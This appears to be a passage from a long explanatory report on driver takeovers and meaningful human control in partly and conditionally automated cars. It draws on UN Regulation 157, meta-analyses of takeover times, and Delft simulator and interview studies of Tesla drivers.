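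Understanding a situation also takes longer than looking at it. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator keeps in mind predictions and decisions about the process rather than raw readings. A driver who has followed the traffic for a minute may know that the van on the right has been drifting and that the car behind is too close for hard braking. Someone who has just looked up from a phone sees the same vehicles but doesn't know this history, though the camera may already have classified them as attentive.

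Interruptions and feedback on performance reduced the decline in vigilance in Mackworth's experiments, which gives some reason to expect that warnings will still help drivers. Arrabito and colleagues cite an experiment in which sonar operators detected more targets, and detected them faster, when the experimenters added artificial ones. The equivalent in a car would be a deliberate error by the automation, which is dangerous on a public road. Bainbridge also warned that operators will not trust a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

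Mütze considers the new monitoring rules a clear improvement but cites no trial that measured their effect on crashes, and he notes doubts about how well the cameras work for different people and in different conditions. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in service, which could supply some of the missing evidence. However, its category of safety-critical occurrences covers collisions that injure someone or set off a safety device such as an airbag, so it leaves out cases where a driver stares at a hazard without recognising it and avoids such a collision by luck.

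## What happens between a takeover request and regained control

When the commuter's traffic jam clears, the Level 3 system issues a takeover request. The driver then has to notice the signal, look up, take hold of the wheel, work out what the traffic is doing, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. The takeover time is the time from the request to the driver's first input, and the time budget is the time from the request to the system's limit. Neither measures how long the driver takes to drive well again.

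### The car reaches a limit

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval rules for this sequence. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties. The original text limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour. The 2023 version allows up to 130, but a system may exceed 60 only if it can change lanes by itself during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

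The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. When the car must issue it depends on how early the car can identify the problem. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. It must issue the demand immediately if it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, or a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

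Tracking depends on this first step, because the car can serve the driver's plan to arrive safely only if it detects what it cannot handle. If it fails silently, the driver receives no request. The first step also matters for tracing. The manufacturer must declare which types of situation will lead to a request, so its engineers and the approval authority cannot easily claim that they did not know about them.

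Many experiments give drivers a harder task than Regulation 157 does. In a typical one, two crashed vehicles block the lane and the driver has a few seconds to avoid them. A car approved under the regulation must stop for a blocked lane by itself, keep driving after it requests a takeover, and brake hard or swerve if a collision is imminent. The typical experiment therefore shows what a driver could do if such a car failed badly, rather than what an ordinary request involves.

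### The driver notices, looks up and takes the wheel

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is still the most comprehensive evidence on how long drivers take to respond to a takeover request. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, most of them published from 2015 onwards. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of that range reflects differences in what the experiments required of drivers. People who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while the longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

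The type of warning matters mainly when one of the options is purely visual. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual signal, although five or fewer studies made each comparison. Someone watching a film can easily miss a light on the dashboard. Regulation 157 requires a visual signal together with a sound or vibration. As soon as the car makes the request, it must suspend films and other activities on its built-in displays. Within four seconds, it must escalate the warning and include a vibration.

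Further refinements to the signal gain little. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles, including a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues that compared seven combinations of light, sound and vibration. Drivers who were watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond with light alone and 1.95 seconds with all three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers should spend less effort inventing signals and more preparing drivers for them.

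Drivers start to move before they fully understand the situation. Experimenters can record when a driver who is watching a film looks away from it, looks at the road, puts their hands on the wheel and first steers or brakes. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the warning.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two events that studies often treat as the same. Motor readiness comes when the driver puts their hands on the wheel or presses the button for manual driving. Two earlier studies found that the time drivers take to reach it barely varies between traffic situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. Conscious control begins with the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal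 more than 10 per cent of the way. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the start of conscious control.

### Phones, sleep, age and practice

Many experiments in the meta-analysis changed one condition and kept the rest the same, so researchers can estimate how much each condition delays or speeds up a driver.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds | Six or more |
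| Holding a device | +1.33 seconds | Six or more |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Watching or reading something hands-free instead of no other task | +0.29 seconds | Six or more |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second | Six or more |

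The time available has the largest effect on takeover time. Drivers with more time take longer because they can check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. Takeover time therefore reflects motivation as well as ability, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average should not necessarily be a design target.

The main problem with phones is holding them. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers in light traffic took 2.58 seconds to take over with no other task and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation. Heavy traffic delayed them more, to 3.52 seconds even without the conversation. Zhang and colleagues would forbid handheld tasks wherever a takeover request can be urgent and suggest a mounted display instead. Regulation 157's rule on displays helps with a film on the dashboard but not with a phone in the driver's hand, which is a matter for national traffic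 law.

Evidence on sleepiness is much weaker. Participants who close their eyes at an experimenter's request are not necessarily asleep, and too few studies recorded drowsiness for the meta-analysis to include it. Regulation 157 addresses sleepiness by requiring the car to check that the driver is available. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement or an input to the controls. Otherwise it must warn the driver, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it must make a takeover request.

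Under these limits, a driver could be asleep for 55 seconds or more before the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. Suppose the driver falls asleep just after passing the check. The car may take 30 seconds to classify them as unavailable, though it may do so sooner. It may then warn them for 15 seconds and wait at least 10 seconds after the takeover request before it begins the manoeuvre. In 55 seconds, a car at 130 kilometres per hour travels about two kilometres. The car is still driving itself, so this is far less dangerous than falling asleep at Level 2, but nobody is ready to help if it fails.

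Age has no consistent effect. Six of the studies compared groups as far apart as 20 and 70 years old, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference overall. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may compensate by engaging less in other tasks or taking over sooner than they need to. Among individual studies, Körber and colleagues found no significant difference, but in a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, young drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds and old drivers who were reading took 4.33. Few studies have included drivers over 80.

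Published average takeover times are shorter than a driver's first takeover on the road would be, because practice speeds people up. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one experimental condition, and they took over about a second faster the second time. A car owner may receive their first urgent request after months of routine ones. This also matters for tracing, because someone who has never experienced an urgent request has little basis for judging whether they could handle one.

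### From the first input to good driving

After the first input, the driver still has to avoid whatever the car could not handle. Liang and colleagues divide the time budget accordingly:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time a designer allows beyond the expected takeover time so that the driver can steady the car and complete a manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues calculated it from ten studies by subtracting the measured takeover times from the recommended time budgets. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. By this estimate, the driver's first input comes less than a third of the way through the time needed for the whole task.

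The estimate is rough. The buffers ranged from about 4 to 12 seconds, partly because the studies used different speeds, situations and standards of success. The recommendations may also depend on which budgets the experimenters tested. In eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended time budget was the longest one tested or longer. In a 2024 experiment at 60 kilometres per hour, for example, Wu and colleagues compared 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and recommended 15, but they might have recommended 20 if they had tested it.

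Experiments with distracted drivers often give them seven seconds to take over, but the 2013 study by Gold and colleagues that helped establish this figure also found that drivers with seven seconds had a poor grasp of the situation. Older participants in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15. But if the request comes long before anything seems wrong, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adapting the time to the driver and the traffic.

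An adaptive time budget would work best for planned events. A car that detects a phone in the driver's hand could announce the motorway exit a few seconds earlier. But however well it predicts the driver's response, it cannot request a takeover for unexpected roadworks before detecting them. It can then gain time only by slowing down, which Regulation 157 allows during a request. Roadworks 250 metres ahead are about 7 seconds away at 130 kilometres per hour and 11 seconds away at 80. Thierry Bellet, one of the twelve researchers interviewed by Kyriakidis and colleagues, considers lower speeds and larger safety margins necessary for drivers to rebuild their picture of the traffic, but points out that they would reduce the capacity of the road. Longer-range sensors, or warnings from cars ahead, would give drivers more time without reducing capacity.

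A fast response can also be a bad one. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that people with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered violently. Researchers have not agreed on how to score a takeover. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators, and these can conflict. For instance, a driver who slams on the brakes stays far from the obstacle, which counts as success on one measure, but may frighten the passengers and the driver behind.

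Liang and colleagues describe the move to conscious control as the start of meaningful human control, but the theory supports a later starting point. A driver who turns the wheel 3 degrees left has passed the usual threshold, but may not know about the motorcycle in the next lane. The car is now following the driver's nearest intention, which does not yet reflect the most important facts. Full tracking resumes when the driver knows enough for their steering to serve their plan to get home safely.

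The United Nations regulation lets the car hand over before that point. During a request, the system may switch off once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and the car has confirmed that they are attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task. This test is stricter than the one in the Florida Tesla, which measured only force on the wheel, but a driver can pass it within a second or two of looking up from a book.

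Other provisions allow the car to reduce its steering support gradually, so that the driver gets used to the wheel again. The car must not switch automatically to a Level 2 mode when the Level 3 system turns off, which removes one cause of mode confusion. If a driver's input would lead to an imminent collision, the car may weaken or block it, as Lucy's car did in the fog.

### Simulators and real roads

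Almost all of these figures come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulator realism had no significant effect on takeover time, but this is weak evidence about takeovers on real roads, because the most realistic category combined the five real-car studies with 40 that used moving simulators.

Being in a simulator could make drivers either slower or faster to take over. They know that a crash cannot hurt them, so they may feel less need to hurry. But they also know that they are in an experiment about automated driving and expect something to happen, which would make them faster than an ordinary commuter. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, from which they calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But this comparison cannot isolate the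 effect of the simulator, because the drivers, warnings and situations also differed.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the direction of an effect may carry over to the road even when its size in seconds does not. A regulator can reasonably rely on the finding that holding a phone slows drivers' takeovers, but should not base a rule on the figure of 2.72 seconds.

### Why the average driver is the wrong driver to design for

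Takeover times have a long tail. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, while a minority take much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose that takeover times have a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. These values are only illustrative and do not come from measurements of individual drivers. The share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is then:

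share slower than t = 1 − Φ(ln(t / 2.5) / 0.5)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For 7 seconds, the value in brackets is 2.06, so about 2 per cent of drivers would take longer. For 10 seconds it is 2.77, so about 0.3 per cent would. A car at 130 kilometres per hour covers about 253 metres in 7 seconds and 361 metres in 10.

The average in this example is 2.8 seconds, close to the figure in the meta-analysis, but it doesn't show how many drivers are slow. Suppose the median stays at 2.5 seconds but the log standard deviation rises to 0.7, as might happen if the cars sold to a wider range of people. The average rises only to 3.2 seconds, but the share of drivers who need more than 10 seconds grows from 0.3 to 2.4 per cent. A manufacturer that compared only the averages would see a delay of less than half a second and miss the increase in slow drivers.

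Even this curve leaves out the most dangerous cases, the participants who never responded. They have no takeover time, so they do not appear in the published averages. If one driver in 200 were asleep when the request came, an additional 0.5 per cent of drivers would miss any deadline, more than the entire tail beyond 10 seconds in the first example. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on such extremes, and that their results cannot show how large a time budget is safe.

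### When nobody takes over

Regulation 157 avoids making the driver's response time decisive by giving the car something to do without one. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which must bring it to a standstill. At a steady 130 kilometres per hour, the sequence looks like this:

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
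| 0 seconds | Warns the driver and keeps driving | 0 metres |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds a vibration | 144 metres |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins the minimum risk manoeuvre | 361 metres |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill | 524 metres |

The last row assumes constant braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre. Stopping then takes 9 seconds and 163 metres. A car that maintains its speed would therefore have to announce a planned exit at least 524 metres ahead.

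With this fallback, the slow drivers in the illustrative example do not crash. The car starts braking for the 0.3 per cent who need more than 10 seconds, and they can still take over while it brakes. This would happen about twice a year to a commuter who receives two requests a day. The danger is now that the car may stop on a motorway, where it is a hazard to everyone behind it.

Under the regulation, the car must stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. It must switch on its hazard lights when the manoeuvre starts, and may change lanes only if that reduces the danger. In terms of tracking, the manoeuvre follows the driver's distant reason, to stay alive, when the driver has given the car no nearer one. It must also take account of other road users, who have equally good reasons for wanting a clear lane.

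The scheme is weakest when an essential part of the car fails, because the driver is then most needed and has the least time to prepare. After a sudden loss of tyre pressure or a brake failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds. It may be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still aim to let the driver take over safely.

Tracing seems better satisfied at this step than at any earlier one. Every engineer who works on the system can know that some drivers will fail to respond, though not which ones. The people who chose the stopping strategy and the officials who approved it can therefore understand its effects and their own part in them. A driver who dozes off also shares responsibility for what happens, but how the law divides liability is a separate question.

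### Checking that the driver is able to respond

Newer rules put more weight on the driver's condition before a takeover request. China's mandatory national standard GB 44721-2026, published on 4 August 2026, is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. According to a Beijing newspaper report, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), the standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems but not automated parking. It requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver and specifies when and how a car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. A Level 3 system must also monitor the driver's ability to take over.

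A driver needs to be more than awake to be able to take over. Most of the example signs in Regulation 157, such as blinking and moving the head, would be present in someone who is absorbed in a phone and needs an extra second or more. According to Liang and colleagues, sensors on the wheel and pedals already give well-tested information about whether a driver is physically ready. Heart-rate devices might reveal something about the driver's mental state, but they are still at an early stage and easily disturbed by movement. Monitoring under the Chinese standard may therefore fail to detect that a driver's mind is wandering, as the cameras in Level 2 cars do.

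The United Nations adopted wider rules on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They cover Level 3 and above. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules do not prescribe fixed test procedures. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes a required check that the person on call is ready before the car hands over control. If that person is missing or fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

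The new rules could also improve the evidence on slow responses. An experiment with 30 people will rarely include the one driver in 350 who needs more than 10 seconds, but a manufacturer with thousands of cars on the road will have many such cases. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must continuously monitor how their systems perform after sale. If manufacturers report each driver's response time and what the driver did next, regulators could base time budgets on the slowest measured responses instead of inferring them from averages.

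None of this monitoring teaches drivers what is expected of them. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a car's technical ability to drive does not ensure that an everyday driver can operate the system safely. It wants the role of the person on call to be clear and consistent across different sets of rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that China's standards would strengthen user training and information. As published, GB 44721-2026 requires manufacturers to explain the system's level, its limits and when the user's role changes. They may use the car's display as well as the manual. Drivers who have read that the car will stop in its lane if they do not respond to a takeover request have a better reason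 to put down their phones than drivers who have only heard a chime.

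## Whether drivers feel and have control in partly automated cars

A carmaker that fully explains the driver's role may still not know what drivers then think and do. Researchers at Delft have studied this for Level 2 cars by analysing interviews with people who drive them and by recording how drivers steered and felt in a simulator. Most earlier studies that applied tracking and tracing to driving relied on crash reports or invented cases.

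### What Tesla drivers expect of their cars

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analysed 99 of the 103 interviews that Nordhoff had collected for other research, leaving out four that were in German. The drivers used two of Tesla's Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. FSD Beta was a test version of Tesla's software that also made turns and steered around obstacles on roads other than motorways. Tesla warned its users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The interviews took place by video call and lasted 78 minutes on average.

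To assess tracking, the researchers treated people's reasons as expectations about safety, and considered those of the driver and the manufacturer. They searched the transcripts for remarks about four safety functions. They counted the manufacturer's expectation as met if a function had behaved as Tesla's website described, and the driver's as met if the driver found it safe or trustworthy.

| Function | Met both expectations | Met only the manufacturer's | Met neither |
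|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Braked for a car that the driver had not seen stopping | Prevented collisions but braked hesitantly in heavy traffic | Braked for an obstacle that did not exist |
| Collision warning | Warned of a car veering in from the next lane | Warned of a turning car about 200 metres ahead | Sounded every three seconds as the display kept rebooting |
| Lane keeping | Held the lane on long motorway trips | Passed too close to parked cars | Drove straight on in a turning lane |
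| Blind spot monitoring | Helped a driver with no peripheral vision on the right | Worked, but one driver disliked the position of the warning symbol | Failed when sunlight blinded a camera |

More than 80 per cent of the remarks about lane keeping and blind spot monitoring fell into the first group. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent, though they matter most when a driver has missed something.

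The test of the manufacturer's expectations is lenient, because Tesla's own description sets the standard. The Tesla in the Florida crash would have passed it, since its systems performed as designed.

### Why drivers felt safe when the car did the wrong thing

An earlier analysis of the same interviews compared drivers' feelings with what the car did in ordinary manoeuvres. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked at remarks about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Their counts for the four tasks add up as follows:

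| What the driver expressed | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had not acted in line with their reasons. Feeling safe was a less reliable sign that it had, because in 13 of 54 cases the car had not done what the driver wanted. One driver felt very safe because they kept a foot on the accelerator and could quickly override sudden braking. Another braked by hand when the car slowed too late for a stop sign, and said they had never felt unsafe. Both drivers' confidence came partly from being able to step in. Other drivers were surprised by a lane change and concluded that the car's choice was better than their own.

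The method probably makes the pattern look neater than it is. The researchers had to judge both the car's behaviour and the driver's feeling from what the driver said, so a complaint about needless braking could count as evidence of both. A driver who never noticed that the car had missed a hazard would not have mentioned it. Suryana and colleagues recommend adding data recorded by the car, which could reveal such cases.

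### What the drivers said about their own role

For tracing, Suryana and colleagues chose to examine the driver's understanding, because Tesla assigns responsibility to the driver. They took their criteria from Tesla's instructions, which tell drivers to stay alert, keep both hands on the wheel, be ready to correct the car, and remain responsible for it.

Of the 99 drivers, 39 said they kept both hands on the wheel and 13 said they kept one on it. Another 16 said their use of their hands depended on the system, while 26 said this about their alertness and 28 about their readiness to step in. They were generally more careful with FSD Beta, which they considered riskier. One driver was "hyper aware" with FSD Beta, while another looked at the scenery and enjoyed the ride with Autopilot. Some rested a hand on the wheel just heavily enough to prevent warnings.

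Several drivers said automation made them more attentive, because they could look further ahead and check their mirrors instead of making small steering corrections. They may be right about some trips, but the road studies of distraction give reason to doubt that automation generally makes drivers more attentive.

Nineteen drivers explicitly accepted responsibility for the car, and one of them expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. The other 80 did not necessarily reject responsibility. The researchers kept only answers that at least five drivers had given, and no opposing view was that common.

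Suryana and colleagues conclude that Autopilot and FSD Beta do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control. Tracking failed in bad weather, on poorly marked roads and in some emergencies. Tracing failed because drivers became less ready to intervene as their confidence in the car grew, even though they knew they were responsible. A proposition accompanying Suryana's dissertation holds that people will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, a carmaker that makes its system feel safer also weakens its customers' sense of responsibility.

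The conclusion about tracing is better supported for drivers than for the system as a whole, because the researchers interviewed no engineers and somebody at Tesla might have satisfied the condition. Even for drivers, these criteria mainly test whether they follow Tesla's instructions, while tracing requires someone to understand what the car can do. A driver could follow every instruction and still believe that the car recognises crossing lorries. By examining only drivers, the researchers also accepted the manufacturer's division of responsibility, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had criticised.

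The drivers were also probably more enthusiastic and more careful than most car owners. The researchers recruited them mainly through online Tesla groups in North America, and Tesla had selected people for FSD Beta partly by their safety scores. This makes their praise for the car weaker evidence and their admitted lapses stronger evidence, especially since they described those lapses to a researcher on camera.

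### Four properties that designers can check

Nordhoff had not designed the interviews to measure meaningful human control, so they included no direct question about it. The Delft researchers designed a questionnaire for that purpose, using four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had derived from tracking and tracing. After each automated drive in the simulator, participants used a scale of 1 to 10 to rate statements based on these properties.

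| Property | What it requires | What drivers rated |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Designers define where the system can and ought to operate, and it stays within those limits | Nothing, because it was the same on every automated drive |
| Shared representations | People and the system have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | Whether the car understood them, they understood the car, and both worked towards the same goal |
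| Ability and authority | People can control the system well enough to act on their responsibility | Whether they had sufficient control |
| Links to responsible people | The system's actions can be linked to people who are aware of their responsibility | Whether they felt responsible |

The third property puts three things in order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A driver who is allowed to take the wheel at any time has full authority over the steering, but has little ability to use it if the car alerts the driver only at the last second. Under the rule that authority and responsibility should not exceed ability, the driver should then have less of both.

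The fourth property includes a forward link and a backward link. The forward link requires people who design or use the system to know that they are responsible when they make decisions about it. The backward link requires that others can readily identify the human decisions that led to an outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. They consider all four properties necessary, but a system that has them may still not be fully under meaningful human control, and they do not say how much of each is enough.

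### Two ways to share a steering wheel

*Linking Behaviour and Perception*, the simulator study with the undetected motorcyclist, compared two ways of dividing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's force through it. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. In this experiment, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, roughly what 100 grams hung from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel would produce. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second, the automation gradually resumed steering.

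Each of the 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and made one manual drive and four automated drives in each mode. They had no pedals, so they could avoid the motorcyclist only by steering. Liu and He (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, distinguish silent failures in which the car does not detect a hazard from those in which it plans a path that conflicts with the hazard. The Delft researchers simulated a detection failure by making the automation follow a pre-recorded path that crossed the motorcyclist's.

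In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, shared control did better on several measures. The differences below are in standard deviations so that times, forces and counts can be compared.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Number of interventions | Higher | 1.37 |
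| Driver's strongest steering force | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer | 0.35 |
| Conflict between steering forces | No clear difference | 0.10 |

Conflict here means the driver and the automation pushing the wheel in opposite directions. The researchers had expected shared control to reduce conflict, but found no evidence that it did.

The two largest differences may be partly due to how the researchers defined the measures. Under shared control, they counted an intervention each time conflict began, but under traded control only when the driver pushed hard enough to switch the automation off. They timed reactions in a similar way. A driver already gripping the wheel when the automation starts to turn it may oppose it at once, before noticing the motorcyclist. The longer time to collision does not depend on these definitions, so it is better evidence that shared control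 helped, although the difference is small.

Drivers also rated shared control higher on having enough control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust. The researchers had made no predictions about these ratings and treat the differences as tentative. In written comments, four participants said having to readjust after abrupt takeovers reduced their sense of control. One participant, however, felt forced into certain moves under shared control and therefore less responsible for them.

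The researchers recommend making it easy for drivers to intervene, but their experiment supports this only when the driver is right and the automation is wrong. If the car has detected a vehicle in the blind spot and the driver has not, a wheel that yields to a light push lets the driver steer into that vehicle. The study also tested only one strength of shared control, and a stiffer or softer wheel might have produced different results. In the dissertation, Suryana describes a continuum from gentle guidance to a force strong enough to drive the car.

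### Late reactions and a stronger feeling of control

The researchers also predicted 15 relationships between what drivers did and how they felt. The data confirmed one of them: the more conflict there was in the steering, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, which was statistically significant but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The data did not clearly support the other 13 predictions.

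One explanation is complacency, where drivers who feel in control relax and react late. The researchers doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. But their statistical model had already adjusted for the mode, and a comparison between modes doesn't show what happens within one. For example, a driver might rate their control 7 after reacting in 0.4 seconds and 8 after 0.8 seconds under shared control, but 5 after 1.2 seconds and 6 after 1.6 seconds under traded control. Reactions are faster and ratings are higher under shared control, yet within each mode the slower reaction gets the higher rating, which complacency could explain.

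The researchers' alternative explanation is that drivers who react late have to make a larger correction, which makes them more aware of their own contribution. A driver who nudges the wheel early may hardly notice doing anything. If this is right, the feeling of control partly reflects the size of the correction. However, how much control drivers felt had no clear relationship with the strongest force they applied. This is some evidence against the explanation, although drivers may have applied that force at a different moment from the correction.

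A third possible explanation is chance. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. An earlier version of the study in Suryana's dissertation used a stricter threshold, dividing 5 per cent by the number of predictions about each feeling, and treated the reaction-time result as exploratory. Five predictions concerned the feeling of control, so the threshold for that feeling is 0.01, which the reaction-time result narrowly misses with a p-value of 0.014. The link between conflict and feeling understood has a p-value of 0.001 and would pass even if 5 per cent were divided by all 15 tests.

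### What a driver's feelings can show

Even the better-supported result is a problem for anyone who wants to measure tracking by asking drivers. Drivers in the simulator felt more understood when the steering forces conflicted less, even though the automation followed a fixed path with fixed settings and could not adapt to what they intended. A manufacturer could therefore raise its scores by softening the steering, without making the car respond to any more human reasons.

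Drivers' feelings were more useful for comparing the two designs than for comparing individual drives, since drivers preferred the mode in which they also reacted faster and kept further from a collision. A licensing authority that relied on ratings alone might pass a driver who felt fully in control but reacted late. It would do better to measure drivers' ability through reaction times and near-collisions, and to ask questions to test what they understand. For example, an examiner could pause the simulator, ask the driver what the car is about to do, and compare the answer with the car's planned path.

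Neither study used a representative sample of drivers. Many of the simulator participants had little experience of automated cars, while the Tesla drivers had a lot. The Tesla drivers also provided no recorded driving data. The simulator posed no real danger, which may have raised the safety ratings. The written comments required interpretation, and two researchers who coded them independently agreed on only 38 of 57 factors before discussing the rest.

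### Why steering data cannot settle who is responsible

Drivers' sense of responsibility was the hardest feeling to connect with their behaviour. The researchers expected drivers to feel more responsible when they intervened more often or moved the car further from its planned path, but found no evidence of either relationship. Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes, which may have left little variation to explain. The study could also have missed a weak relationship because it had only 24 participants.

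The participants' comments suggest that two drivers could leave identical steering records even if one had accepted the role of supervisor and the other had given it little thought. One person felt responsible even when not actively steering, because they knew they were the responsible party. Another felt less responsible after finding that the car could complete a manoeuvre without help. Some felt more responsible because they distrusted the system, much as the Tesla drivers were more careful with FSD Beta.

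The researchers had also told all participants before the experiment that they had to intervene if the automation behaved unsafely. They suggest that this instruction was enough to make participants feel responsible, even where the system limited their ability to act on that responsibility. The ordering in the third property implies that a driver who has accepted more responsibility than they are able to fulfil needs a better system or less responsibility.

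These results support Suryana's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot establish tracing. Questionnaires can help, but this one covered only the forward link, and only for the driver. Establishing the backward link would require the manufacturer's records, because steering records don't show which engineer decided how hard the automation should push or who approved that choice.

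## The case for skipping conditional automation

Better steering wheels, closer monitoring and clearer manuals are all meant for cars that still need a driver on hand. Carmakers could instead remove that need by skipping conditional automation and going straight from cars that people drive to cars that never need a person to take over while driving themselves.

### Three kinds of "dual-mode" car

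This proposal draws on what Santoni de Sio wrote about dual-mode vehicles in the 2016 white paper. Authors use "dual-mode vehicle" for three different kinds of car.

| Where the term appears | Who watches the road in automated mode | Who responds if the system fails | Typical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2016 | The system | The system | Drives itself on well-mapped motorways |
| Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019 | The driver | The driver | A Tesla with Autopilot |
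| SAE International, 2021 | The system | The system | Can make a whole trip with or without a driver |

The automated system in the white paper's car does its own monitoring and provides its own back-up, which makes it an SAE Level 4 system with a restricted operational design domain. Santoni de Sio nevertheless discusses it under the heading of partial automation, together with Tesla's Autopilot. The claim that dual-mode vehicles keep responsibility clear may therefore be true of the white paper's car but not of the Tesla. SAE International would not call the white paper's car dual-mode if it drove itself only on motorways, because a person would have to drive the rest of the trip.

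### The argument from a clean division

The case for skipping Level 3 can be set out in five steps:

1. Responsibility for a car is clear when the car responds to the reasons of people who are able to answer for it.
2. A clean division achieves this. When the driver is fully in charge, the car responds to the driver. When the system is fully in charge, the car responds to the reasons of its designers and the road planners.
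3. Shared or on-call control does not achieve it reliably, because the car's safety then depends on a person who may be unwilling or unable to do their part.
4. Conditional automation puts a person on call.
5. Carmakers should therefore skip conditional automation.

Santoni de Sio supports the first three steps but does not draw the conclusion. He says a clean division is "probably" the ideal, but only if engineers have properly designed and tested how the car works with the road. For shared control he suggests remedies, such as a display showing drivers what they are supposed to do, new training and licensing, and nudges to take or release the wheel. Reaching the fifth step requires the further claim that these remedies will not work well enough.

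The third step covers several kinds of failure. Drivers may trust the car too much and leave it in control in a situation it cannot handle, which Santoni de Sio calls overdelegation. They may also trust it too little, or overrate themselves, and take over when the car would have handled the situation better. Even a driver who judges the car correctly may have too little time to understand the traffic before having to drive.

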